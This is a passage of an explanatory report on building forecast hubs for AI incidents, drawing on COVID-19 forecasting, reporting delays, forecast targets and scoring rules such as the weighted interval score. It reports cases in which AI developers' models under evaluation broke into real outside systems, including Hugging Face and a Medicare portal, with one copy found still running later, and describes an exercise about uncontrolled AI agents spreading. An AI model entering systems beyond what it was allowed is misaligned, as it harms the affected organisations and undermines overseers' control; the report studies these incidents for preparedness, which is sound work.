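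The tightest reporting deadlines apply to the most severe harm. That makes sense for emergency response, but forecasters would want to hear about the smaller events that come first. By the time a company has to report that critical infrastructure has failed, the most useful period for forecasting may be over.

### Why databases of news reports cannot supply live data

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development collect AI incidents, largely from news reports. They are useful for studying what kinds of incident have occurred, but they cannot serve as a forecast hub's case counts because they do not show how many incidents are happening now.

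An incident cannot enter such a database until someone has made it public. On 1 August 2026, a perfectly maintained database could have included the Hugging Face intrusion and three break-ins by Anthropic's models, which the company had disclosed two days earlier. It would have missed the Medicare breach of 19 June, the Philadelphia tip of 18 July, and a fourth break-in by an Anthropic model, which dated from January.

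A nowcast could correct for these gaps if the delays followed a pattern, but so far they have not. Hugging Face's breach became public after 5 days, the Philadelphia tip after 83 days, the Medicare breach after about 97 days, and Anthropic's January incident after more than seven months. With so few cases and such a wide range, nobody could estimate what fraction of June's incidents would normally be public by August.

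The delays also depend on when companies decide to look. Anthropic began its review in response to OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents. The search missed a set of records that also turned out to involve internet access, including the fourth incident, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR. Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

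A chart of incidents by publication date would therefore show a sudden rise from mid-July onwards. Part of that rise came from companies searching their old records, like the false spike from San Antonio's backlog. A company that has not searched adds nothing to the count, so it looks the same in a database as one that searched and found nothing.

Dates in news reports can also be wrong. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports the Prime Minister as saying that the agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 July, but the tabled documents date the breach to 19 June. A database that copied the article would record the event 29 days late and make it seem that OpenAI had noticed within 25 days instead of 54. Dates can vary even in careful coverage. Forlini dated Hugging Face's reconstruction to 27 July in one article and 29 July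 in another.

Withholding victims' names can also make incidents harder to count. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. The company briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI's August report likewise refers to one affected company only as "Organization 1". These precautions are reasonable, but if a victim later publishes its own account, as the Philadelphia police did, a database editor may be unable to tell whether it describes a new incident or one already counted.

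A better database would record four dates for each incident: when it happened, when the developer discovered it, when the affected organisation learned of it, and when the public did. It would also keep every earlier version of each entry, as COVIDcast did for epidemic data. After enough incidents, analysts could use those dates to build a reporting triangle and estimate how many recent incidents were still missing. The database would still be slow, because an incident can't be recorded until someone discovers it.

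The nearest thing to live data in July 2026 was the two companies' own logs and alerts. A hub could have used them only if the companies had shared them or the law had let someone demand them.

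## Choosing what to forecast in an AI incident

Even with access to the companies' logs, a hub would have to decide what to ask its forecasters. The COVID-19 hubs mainly forecast cases, hospital admissions and deaths, because health departments were already counting them. Nobody keeps standard counts for AI incidents. A hub would therefore need questions whose answers people could agree on afterwards, such as how many organisations will have confirmed a break-in by noon on Friday, rather than how bad the incident will get.

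### What makes a target usable

A forecast is useful if someone would act differently depending on the number. The first version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public system covering known software flaws, estimated how likely attackers were to use each flaw within a year of its publication. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports that security staff found this impractical because they decide what to fix one patching cycle at a time. Later versions therefore forecast the next 30 days.

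Some decisions don't require a forecast. Replacing a password takes little effort, so a Hugging Face customer who read the notice of 16 July had good reason to do it whether the chance of theft was 5% or 50%.

A forecast target must also be something that someone records, so that the forecast can be scored. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025) projected how large a COVID-19 outbreak in Michigan would be six weeks after a single infected person arrived. The 95% interval was 1,500 to 15,100 for daily reported cases, and 12,000 to 653,000 for actual infections, including unreported ones. Nobody could have scored the second projection properly, because no one counts unreported infections. "Computer systems compromised" would be a poor target for the same reason. "Organisations that have confirmed a break-in" would be better, because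 confirmations leave a record.

Sometimes the data needed to resolve a question never appear. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and, a few months later, to find the answers. A human forecaster checked 100 of the questions and judged that three had no valid answer because the data were unavailable, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped their collection. The agents' answers were right about 95% of the time. That is encouraging for a hub that might have to write its questions within an hour, although these questions covered ordinary news and had weeks to resolve.

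Forecast questions need exact wording before the incident begins. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels from 0 to 5 for AI systems that escape human control. Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled evaluations, and the description of level 4 includes measurable harm. The Hugging Face intrusion came out of a controlled evaluation and harmed an outside company, so one reader might put it at level 1 and another at level 4. The levels may help officials discuss the risk, but a hub could not score a forecast of "level 4 by Friday" without tighter definitions.

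A target should also resolve soon. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question set on the public forecasting website Metaculus, includes a question on whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. That question could stay open for decades, so the set also includes four nearer-term questions whose answers should shift the long-term forecast. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, found such questions by asking experts to map out which earlier events would be most informative. In an AI incident, forecasters might ask whether a second victim will come forward within 24 hours, because the answer could shift their forecast of the eventual number of victims.

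### The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Short-term forecasts help with decisions about the next few days, such as how many staff to call in. They help less with choosing between policies, because each forecast accounts for the policy the forecaster expects. To compare policies, officials need a scenario projection for each one.

The Scenario Modeling Hub started producing these in December 2020, shortly before vaccines became available. Its ninth round, in autumn 2021, dealt with whether to vaccinate children aged 5 to 11. Loo, Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs*, describe the process, which ran roughly as follows:

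1. The hub's coordinators, the modelling teams and public health officials agreed on four scenarios: vaccinating the children or not, each with and without a new variant.
2. Each team ran its own model on all four.
3. The coordinators combined the results into one projection per scenario and discussed them with the teams.
4. They sent a report to officials, published the projections, and later compared them with events.

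The projections showed that, if no new variant emerged, vaccination would prevent 7–9% of cases, hospital admissions and deaths across all ages between November 2021 and mid-March 2022. The federal vaccine advisory committee used this as evidence when it recommended the vaccine.

In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) regard scenarios that pair a decision with an uncertainty as the most important design for decision-makers. These scenarios show whether the better option stays better if the uncertain factor changes. In an AI incident, the decision might be whether to disconnect a shared service, and the uncertainty might be whether the agents have another way in. If disconnecting the service is better in both cases, officials can act before they know whether the agents have another way in.

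The hub took five weeks on average, and never less than two, to go from agreed scenarios to published projections. It moved faster when Omicron arrived, publishing one round on 31 December 2021 and a revision 11 days later. For an incident that doubles in hours, a hub would have to prepare its scenarios and models beforehand, then fill in only the current numbers.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, compared the 14 published rounds of projections with what happened. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant invalidated them. The scenarios varied factors such as vaccine coverage. For 14 of the 19 factors that the evaluators could check, the true value mostly lay between the high and low assumptions.

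The evaluators scored the models only on the scenarios and weeks closest to reality, about 31% of the total. The combined projections' 95% intervals contained 78–80% of outcomes, compared with about 40% for a typical single model. Their weighted interval scores (lower is better) were 39–58% lower than those of a "no change" baseline. But they were 41–48% higher than those of the US Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecasts for cases and admissions, and about twice as high for deaths. The forecasts had the advantage of more recent data, while the projections had the advantage of being scored only on scenarios chosen afterward as the most realistic.

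The projections were worst at anticipating rises. When numbers went up, the central projection showed an increase in only 24% of cases, a decrease in 23%, and little change in the rest.

### Why a projection can be right by accident

A projection can miss because the model was wrong or because its assumptions did not come true. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, separate the two:

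projected − observed = (projected − what would have happened under the assumptions) + (what would have happened under the assumptions − observed)

Suppose a model projects 800 hospital admissions if half of the population is vaccinated, but 70% get the vaccine and there are 600 admissions. The projection looks 200 too high, but if there would have been 900 admissions at 50% coverage, the model was actually 100 too low and the extra vaccination prevented 300. The model's error partly offset the error in assumed coverage, so adjusting the model downwards would make it worse.

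Nobody can observe the 900. The hub's evaluators dealt with this problem by scoring only the most realistic scenarios. Howerton and Lessler recommend that approach only when nothing better is possible. They prefer either to rerun each model with the conditions that occurred or to estimate the missing outcome from places where conditions differed. Both methods need many comparable cases, and their simulated test used 50 locations. An AI incident that hit hundreds of organisations might provide enough variation, but a break-in at one company would not.

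### When a forecast changes the outcome

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the behaviour it predicted, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts. Epidemic forecasts can have the same effect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a deliberately simple example. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a surge is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the surge, and without it the surge always comes. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads officials to prevent the surge, while any other forecast lets it happen, so no published probability can be correct.

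The sharp threshold causes this problem. If the true chance of a surge instead fell steadily from 100% to 0% as the published forecast rose from 0% to 100%, a forecast of 50% would be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, made the general argument in 1954.

Conditional forecasts avoid this problem. The forecasters publish one probability for each action, such as a 100% chance of a surge without distancing and 0% with it. Both are correct whatever officials decide. Forecasters can still combine them into an unconditional forecast if someone estimates how likely each action is. For example, if there is a 60% chance that a company will disconnect a service, and an attack has a 30% chance of spreading if the service is disconnected and an 80% chance if it is not, the overall chance of spread is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50%.

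This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action it names. An attacker who read the forecast and changed plans would break that condition, even if every defender did as expected. A hub might therefore have to show some forecasts only to defenders. It could also forecast too short a time ahead for anyone to react, as Bracher and colleagues did in Germany and Poland. With automated attackers, that time might be minutes.

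Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because officials take only one of the actions. If they always take the one with the best forecast, forecasters may have a reason to mislead them, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes. Suppose isolating a network has a 60% chance of stopping an attack, and patching alone has a 10% chance. The forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the attack stops and 0 if it doesn't. Honest forecasts lead officials to isolate the network, for an expected penalty of 0.24, but a forecaster who gives isolation only a 5% chance leads them to patch instead, which lowers the expected penalty to 0.09.

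A forecaster who reports honestly leads officials to isolate the network and can expect a penalty of 0.24. The forecaster could instead dishonestly give isolation a 5% chance of working, and officials would then choose patching. Because the forecaster gave the true 10% for patching, the expected penalty would be only 0.09, even though the attack would probably continue.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot in general prevent this kind of distortion. One solution they propose is to reward forecasters partly for how well the resulting decision turns out. Using many forecasters would also help, because no single forecaster could then easily steer the decision.

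### What participants in RAND's exercises wanted to know

RAND, a US research organisation, ran four crisis exercises in 2025 in which participants played senior officials advising the president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, "Robot Insurgency". In it, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading worldwide.

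The players most wanted to know who was responsible, because different culprits called for incompatible responses. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. Forecasters could assign a probability to each suspect, and a later attribution might settle the question.

Players also asked what similar attacks might follow in the coming days. This is the easiest of their questions to turn into a forecast, and the forecast would have affected their decisions, since they said uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action. Their questions about the economic cost of emergency measures need scenario projections instead. In two of the exercises, players wanted to know how the public would react. Surveys could help to track those reactions.

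Forecasting would have helped little with their other needs. They wanted to know which connected systems the government could shut down and which vulnerable infrastructure to unplug first. Someone must compile inventories of these in advance. They also wanted to understand what the AI agents were trying to achieve, but forecasts of the agents' goals may be impossible to score if the agents never communicate.

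Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts. The designers also chose an extreme scenario. The exercises are good evidence of what people ask for in a simulated crisis, but they did not test whether forecasts would have improved decisions.

### Four possible targets

A hub could define forecast targets for several of these concerns before any incident. The rules below are proposals that nobody has tested in a real incident.

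| Target | Question and resolution rule | Who would hold the data |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations affected | How many organisations will have confirmed unauthorised entry by noon on Friday? Count the owner of each account or program entered, not the company hosting it. | Victims and the AI developer |
| Time to containment | How many hours after the first public notice will the last unauthorised activity occur? Resolve after seven days with none in the logs. | Victims, the developer and cloud providers |
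| Recurrence within 30 days | Will the same developer's agents enter another outside system within 30 days of containment? Give a provisional answer on day 30 and a final one 180 days later. | Mainly the developer |
| Share of systems patched | Of the vulnerable systems that a scan finds on day 1, what share will run corrected software on day 7? List systems that have disappeared separately. | Internet-scanning organisations and the software's maker |

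The rule about hosting companies would have avoided the confusion over Modal Labs in July by counting Modal's customer but not Modal itself.

A hub that asks when an incident will be contained also has to define which systems count. In July, the agents' activity in Hugging Face's systems ended more than two weeks before OpenAI found one more copy of its research models running. The hub would have to specify whether it meant the victim's systems or the developer's, and it might well need a separate question for each.

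The recurrence question has two deadlines because the developer may not notice a new break-in for months. A "no" after 30 days would mean only that nobody had reported a new break-in yet.

Forecasters have at least a rough baseline for patching. Jacobs and colleagues cite a survey of hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws each month. At that rate, more than a third would remain after six months. An emergency fix for a widely publicised flaw should go faster, but a forecast that most systems will be safe within a week would need a specific reason.

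### Computer worms and software flaws

Forecasters would not have to start from nothing, because researchers have long modelled computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, in much the same way as epidemics. In the simplest model,

new infections per hour = K × I × (1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines, N is the number of vulnerable ones, and K is how many new machines each infected one reaches per hour at the start. Growth is nearly exponential at first and slows as the worm runs out of targets.

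The Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours in July 2001, doubling roughly every 37 minutes in its early phase. The equation reproduced this early growth well but overstated the later spread, when owners were patching machines and the worm's own traffic was clogging networks. Slammer, in January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Its spread followed the equation's curve for only the first few minutes, until it also ran short of network capacity. Researchers fitted these curves afterwards, so the good fits do not show that anyone could have forecast either worm's spread.

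N is hard to estimate from early data. When 500 machines are infected, growth is only about 2.5% slower with 20,000 vulnerable machines than with two million, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. Brouwer and colleagues describe a related problem in epidemics, where a large at-risk population with a small share of cases reported can produce the same curve as a small population with a large share reported. They consider projections from the exponential phase generally unreliable beyond two weeks. AI agents can choose their targets and change methods, so K may not stay constant either.

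EPSS has a better record of real forecasts. Every day it publishes the probability that attackers will use each known flaw in the next 30 days. It learns from attacks recorded by several security organisations' sensors, and from information such as whether anyone has published code that exploits the flaw. Its fifth version came out in June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, which helped create the system, reports that this version scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The third version scored 0.779 on older data, so these scores are comparable only within a single test.

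In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) independently tested the fourth version of EPSS. They ranked 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025 by their EPSS scores 30 days after publication and selected the top 5%. Over the next 180 days, the US government's cybersecurity agency added 40 of the 38,368 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The EPSS list included 16 of those 40, and a list of the same length based on the standard severity score included 5. For flaws published in early 2026, the EPSS list included 3 of 11 and the severity list included 4, but the severity count could have been anything from 1 to 5 depending on how the researchers broke ties.

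For a fast-moving incident, the flaws they had to exclude matter at least as much. By the 30-day mark, 92 of the 2025 flaws were already in the catalogue, more than twice as many as were added later. EPSS publishes scores before then, but it also has trouble with the fastest cases. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that 42% of flaws that attackers exploited within a day had an EPSS score below 10%. EPSS also cannot score undisclosed flaws. It could help defenders decide what to patch first during an AI incident, but it does not estimate how many organisations the agents will enter.

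### July 2026 as forecast questions

A hub could have opened questions on the Hugging Face intrusion as soon as the company announced it. The table lists some questions that would have made sense on each of three dates, given only what was public by then.

| Asked on | Question | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Will anyone publicly identify the agents' operator by 31 July? | Yes, on 21 July |
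| 16 July | Was it a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, a freely downloadable model, or something else? | Something else: OpenAI's own models under test |
| 16 July | Will either the victim or the operator report by 31 July that the agents entered accounts or systems elsewhere? | Yes, on 28 July |
| 21 July | Will OpenAI have stopped every copy of the research models involved by 28 July? | No; it found one running on 29 July |
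| 21 July | Will another AI developer disclose by 21 August that its models broke into outside systems? | Yes; Anthropic did on 30 July |
| 21 July | Will OpenAI's agents break into another organisation's systems by 20 August? | No final answer yet |
| 27 July | Will either company revise the list of affected services by 3 August? | Yes, on 28 and 29 July |
| 27 July | Will OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive survive independent review? | Largely not; reviewers gave a different main motive in August |

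The second question would have failed without "something else", because neither of the explanations that Hugging Face had suggested was right.

The question about other developers might have been the most useful to a regulator, because a high probability on 21 July would have supported asking every large developer to search its records at once.

The answers to several of these questions depend on what a company announces. On 20 July, some OpenAI staff already knew the answer to the first one, and the company could decide when to make it public. A hub that let employees forecast on such questions might gain valuable information, but it would also give them a way to leak it. Forecasts about announcements can also mislead readers about the incident. A low chance that OpenAI would report more victims by Friday could mean that there were no more victims or that its investigators were slow.

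These questions are also easier to choose with hindsight. A list written on 16 July would probably have included questions about the theft of customers' data or a ransom demand. Nobody knows what probabilities forecasters would have given to any of them.

A short-term forecast can take months to resolve. For the recurrence question, a hub could have recorded only a provisional answer on 20 August, and the final answer would come on 16 February 2027 under the 180-day rule.

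## How forecasts are scored and how accurate the pandemic hubs were

Researchers scored millions of pandemic forecasts once the outcomes were known, mostly with the weighted interval score (WIS). Forecasts of deaths were fairly accurate, but forecasts of cases were so inaccurate during surges that the CDC stopped posting them.

### The weighted interval score

Teams sent the US hub a median and several prediction intervals for each quantity. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to turn these into a single number once the outcome is known. Each interval first gets a score of its own:

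interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the interval, so u − l is its width. α is the probability the forecaster assigned to outcomes outside the interval, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval. d is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, or zero if the outcome fell inside.

The WIS averages these scores together with the error of the median:

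WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × interval score over all intervals] ÷ (K + ½)

y is the outcome, m is the median, and K is the number of intervals, which was 11 for deaths and 3 for cases. The result is in the units of the data, such as deaths or patients. For a forecast with no intervals, it is simply the distance between the median and the outcome.

Suppose a hospital has 80 COVID-19 patients this week and 200 next week. Forecast A predicted growth, while baseline B used this week's count as its median. Each had one 80% interval, so α is 0.2 and K is 1. The penalty is 2/0.2 = 10 points for each patient by which the actual count falls outside the interval.

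| | Forecast A | Baseline B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 80 |
| 80% interval | 60–160 | 50–110 |
| Interval score | 100 + 10 × 40 = 500 | 60 + 10 × 90 = 960 |
| ½ × error of the median | 50 | 60 |
| 0.1 × interval score | 50 | 96 |
| WIS | 100 ÷ 1.5 = 66.7 | 156 ÷ 1.5 = 104 |

Both forecasts were much too low, but A was less wrong. Its score divided by the baseline's is 66.7/104 = 0.64, so its penalty was 36% smaller. If the count had stayed at 80, A would have scored 13.3 and B only 4, because B's median would have been right and its interval was narrower.

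Because of the factor 2/α, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their honest interval. If a forecaster raises the upper end of an 80% interval by one patient, the extra width always worsens the score by 1 point, but the penalty for missing falls by 10 points if the outcome lies above the interval. Raising the upper end therefore improves the expected score as long as the forecaster sees more than a 10% chance of a higher outcome. The best upper end is where that chance is exactly 10%, which is where an honest 80% interval ends. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

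Earlier influenza contests used the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome and can rank forecasts differently from the WIS. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds, centred on 60 and 80, when the true need is 190. The logarithmic score slightly favours the forecast centred on 60, because its wider spread gave 190 a little more probability. The WIS, where lower is better, favours the one centred on 80, by 87.8 to 103.9, because it was closer to 190. That forecast would also have led to better preparation. But the logarithmic score is infinitely bad if a forecast gave the outcome no chance, and Bracher and colleagues suggest that it may suit situations in which a single misguided forecast could do serious harm. Some questions about AI incidents would involve that risk.

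### Coverage and the baseline

Coverage is easier to explain to officials than the WIS. If a team's 95% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes, the team is overconfident. But a team could cover every outcome by forecasting between zero and a million patients each week, so coverage has to be used with a score that penalises wide intervals.

A WIS is hard to interpret without a baseline. An average penalty of 66.7 patients would be terrible for a small hospital and excellent for a whole country, and whether a score is good also depends on how hard the period was to forecast. Dividing a model's WIS by the baseline's gives a relative WIS, and a value below 1 means the model did better than assuming no change. Because some teams skipped weeks or states, the evaluators compared each pair of models only on forecasts that both had made, and calculated the relative WIS from those comparisons.

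### Forecasts of deaths

Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models of weekly US deaths, including the hub's ensemble and its baseline. Their evaluation covered 556,050 predictions over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Across forecasts of one to four weeks ahead, the ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, and its 50% intervals contained 53%. Seventeen other models also beat the baseline, but nine did not. Individual models' 95% intervals contained from 31% to 93% of outcomes.

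Forecasts were less accurate at longer horizons, but the baseline's accuracy worsened faster. The baseline's average WIS rose from 35.8 deaths at one week to 70.1 at four, while the best score at each horizon rose from 24.9 to 39.9. The hub's leaders, Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), found the same pattern in the ensemble, whose relative WIS improved from 0.67 at one week to 0.53 at four. The ensemble's 95% intervals still contained 88% of observed death counts at four weeks.

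The models added less for the coming week, and a separate test was less favorable still. *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts* (Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues, 2022) found that no team outperformed a simple statistical benchmark one week ahead, although some did at three and four weeks. How good the one-week death forecasts look therefore depends partly on which simple method they are compared with.

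Even the death forecasts tended to be too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. Cramer and colleagues looked closely at waves in several states. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95% of outcomes but were very wide.

### Forecasts of cases

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases that 24 teams submitted between July 2020 and December 2021. Only 7 of 22 teams' models beat the baseline at the state level, while 11 did at the national level. Some teams' 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of outcomes.

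The failures happened mostly during surges. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the 95% intervals contained the observed value. In November 2020 this was true even of the hub ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts, which were usually the most reliable available.

Average coverage can hide weeks when coverage was poor. Reich and colleagues put the ensemble's one-week coverage at about 90% over the whole period they studied, for both cases and deaths. In a made-up example, if coverage were 97% in 63 weeks and 45% in the other ten, the average would still be about 90%. An official who relied on that average would be badly misled in the ten weeks that mattered most.

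Lopez and colleagues sorted each state's weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases, using estimates of how many people each infected person went on to infect. Relative to the baseline's average performance, most teams did worst while cases were rising and next worst while they were falling. Forecasts that clearly predicted an increase were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks. Many models picked up a surge but then projected that it would continue just as it was ending.

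The baseline beat most teams when cases were rising or falling fast, even though it always predicted no change. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to the baseline's wider prediction intervals. Many teams had a more sensible central forecast than the baseline, but their intervals were far too narrow.

Late corrections to the data do not seem to explain the poor results. The evaluators reached the same conclusions when they excluded weeks whose counts had later changed, and again when they excluded weeks with obvious reporting anomalies.

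One team, LNQ, did better than the hub's ensemble on most measures, and its 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes for the nation, states and large counties. It combined three machine-learning models and adjusted their weights by hand each week. But it stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so nobody knows how well it would have forecast them.

### How scoring led the CDC to stop posting case forecasts

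The hub's staff scored forecasts during the pandemic, and in 2021 they began to act on the results. On 6 September they cut the ensemble's published case forecasts from four weeks ahead to two. By 27 September they had cut them to one week and limited hospitalisation forecasts to 14 days. Death forecasts still ran to four weeks.

Reich and colleagues admit that they set no criteria in advance for deciding which forecasts were reliable enough to publish. After looking at the results, they settled on an informal rule that coverage of a forecast's 95% intervals must never stay below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. Almost all the forecasts they withdrew had failed this test. The intervals for cases three and four weeks ahead contained less than 80% of outcomes overall.

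They also looked for a better model to publish instead. One promising model used data on new variants and predicted several upswings fairly well, but often overshot badly near the peak. Others beat the ensemble for weeks at a time before doing much worse.

When Omicron arrived, the one-week forecasts failed too. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's *2021 12 28 weekly report* (2021) gave a 95% interval of about 1.06 million to 2.03 million cases for the week ending 1 January. The upper end was nearly twice the lower, even though the week had already begun when teams submitted their forecasts.

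The CDC stopped posting case forecasts that December, according to Lopez and colleagues. The last set it posted had the worst WIS of the whole period, and in most places the number of cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon. A notice reposted in January, HHS's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), from the CDC's parent department, explained that the agency would not summarise case forecasts again until their performance had improved for a sustained period. It also warned readers not to use the remaining forecasts to decide whether or when a trend was about to change quickly. (The CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* page dates the end of case forecasts to February 2022, perhaps because the hub was still collecting them in January.)

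The withdrawal left the public without an official case forecast at the start of the largest wave so far, but the scores suggest that they lost little of value. The timing is harder to defend. Coverage had already collapsed in November 2020, and the CDC went on posting case forecasts for another 13 months. A rule agreed beforehand would have forced the CDC to decide earlier, or at least to debate the decision earlier.

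### Why deaths were easier to forecast than cases

People who die of COVID-19 have usually tested positive some time earlier, so a rise in cases gives warning of a rise in deaths. Nearly all the death models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated used case counts. Forecasters of cases had no comparable signal in the official data, and the outside signals that McDonald and colleagues tested improved forecasts only modestly. Case counts ran only slightly ahead of hospital admissions, which may be why hospitalisation forecasts also failed beyond two weeks.

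The delay between infection and death makes deaths predictable, but it also makes forecasts of them less useful. By the time deaths are about to rise, the infections that will cause them have already happened. Officials can prepare hospitals and mortuaries, but slowing transmission will no longer prevent most of those deaths.

Something similar would probably hold for AI incidents, though this is only an analogy. The number of organisations that will confirm a break-in by Friday depends largely on break-ins that have already happened, so forecasters with access to early investigations or security alerts might predict it quite well. The number of new break-ins by Friday would be more valuable to know but much harder to forecast, because it depends on what the agents do next and which defences hold. A hub should report its accuracy separately for the two, because good scores on confirmations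 could otherwise give officials false confidence in its forecasts of new break-ins.

### Scores tied to usefulness

A forecast can beat the baseline and still be too inaccurate to be useful. *When are predictions useful?* (Marshall, Parker and Gardner, 2024) proposes a weighted contextual interval score, which depends on δ, the largest error the user can tolerate. The median's penalty is its error divided by δ, capped at 1. Each interval's penalty is α/(2δ) times its interval score, also capped at 1. The score is the average of these penalties, so 0 is perfect and 1 is useless.

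In the earlier example of a hospital with 200 patients, forecast A would score 0.50 and baseline B 0.72 if the hospital could add or remove 150 beds in a week. If it could add or remove only 40, both would score 1. A was still closer to the truth, but a hospital that had prepared for 100 patients could not have added enough beds in time.

Marshall and colleagues applied the score to the US hub's four-week hospitalisation forecasts from May 2021 to May 2022. They based δ on how much each state's bed capacity had changed over similar periods in the past. The forecasts became much less useful during surges and declines in states across the country. The WIS also showed this weakness, but this score measures it in terms of what hospitals could do in response.

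A demonstration with 42 Maryland hospitals used a δ that grew with the forecast horizon, because a hospital with two weeks' notice can move more beds than one with two days' notice. Although less certain, the 14-day forecasts generally scored better than the two-day ones. The researchers made these forecasts afterwards with their own model, using data that may have included later corrections, so the result shows how the score works but not how well anyone forecast at the time.

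The score is not proper, so forecasters could expect to score better by reporting a forecast they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance of no new patients, a 30% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of 200. The forecaster's median is 100. If δ is 50, reporting a median of 100 has an expected penalty of 0.7, but reporting zero lowers it to 0.6, because an error of 200 gets the same penalty as an error of 100. Marshall and colleagues therefore recommend the score only for looking back at past forecasts, and not for ranking competitors or building an ensemble.

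It also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, as does the WIS. In an AI incident, preparing for 50 affected organisations when there are 10 might waste a weekend of staff time, but preparing for 10 when there are 50 could leave 40 without help. Officials would have to decide how much worse one error is than the other, ideally before anyone makes a forecast.

### Scoring forecasts during an AI incident

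Forecasting would start soon after somebody noticed the incident, when a spreading incident would probably still be growing. Pandemic case forecasts did worst during periods of growth, even though the forecasters had months of data from 50 states. If forecasters of an AI incident were similarly overconfident, their 95% intervals might contain the outcome only about half the time. Nobody has measured this for AI, and until someone does, officials would be unwise to assume the intervals are more reliable than that.

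The pandemic baseline, a forecast of no change, would also need replacing. If the number of compromised systems doubled every 12 hours, that forecast would be four times too low after one day, and almost any forecast of growth would beat it. A more demanding baseline would assume that growth continues at its latest rate, with a wide prediction interval. Forecasters would then have to show that they could tell when growth was about to slow or speed up.

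Rapid growth would distort the average score too. A median forecast of half the true number is off by 50 systems when the true number is 100, and by 800 when it is 1,600. The last few forecasts would therefore dominate the average. Scoring the logarithms of the counts would treat both errors equally.

Scores would also arrive late. Nobody can score a 24-hour forecast until 24 hours have passed, when an incident doubling every 12 hours would be four times as large. The US hub had results from every state each week and could wait three weeks before judging its intervals unreliable, but an AI hub might have only one count per round. If its 95% intervals were well calibrated and misses were independent, both forecasts in a consecutive pair would miss only once in 400 pairs on average, so a hub could agree beforehand to widen or withdraw its forecasts after two misses in a row.

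One incident would produce far too few results to show who the best forecasters were. Suppose one forecaster has a 60% chance of scoring better than another on each question. Over ten independent questions, the better forecaster would still tie or lose overall more than a third of the time. It would take about 200 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this difference from luck at the usual 5% significance level. Questions about the same incident also would not be independent, because one surprise, such as a second group of agents, could make all the forecasts wrong at once.

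The pandemic hubs had far more data than an AI hub would have, and they found it hard to rank their forecasters. Every model that forecast deaths scored best on at least some predictions, and the leading models changed from one phase of the pandemic to another. An AI hub could not rank its forecasters during an incident, so it would have to score them in practice rounds beforehand. Newly disclosed software flaws and ordinary cyberattacks could supply questions that resolve within days.

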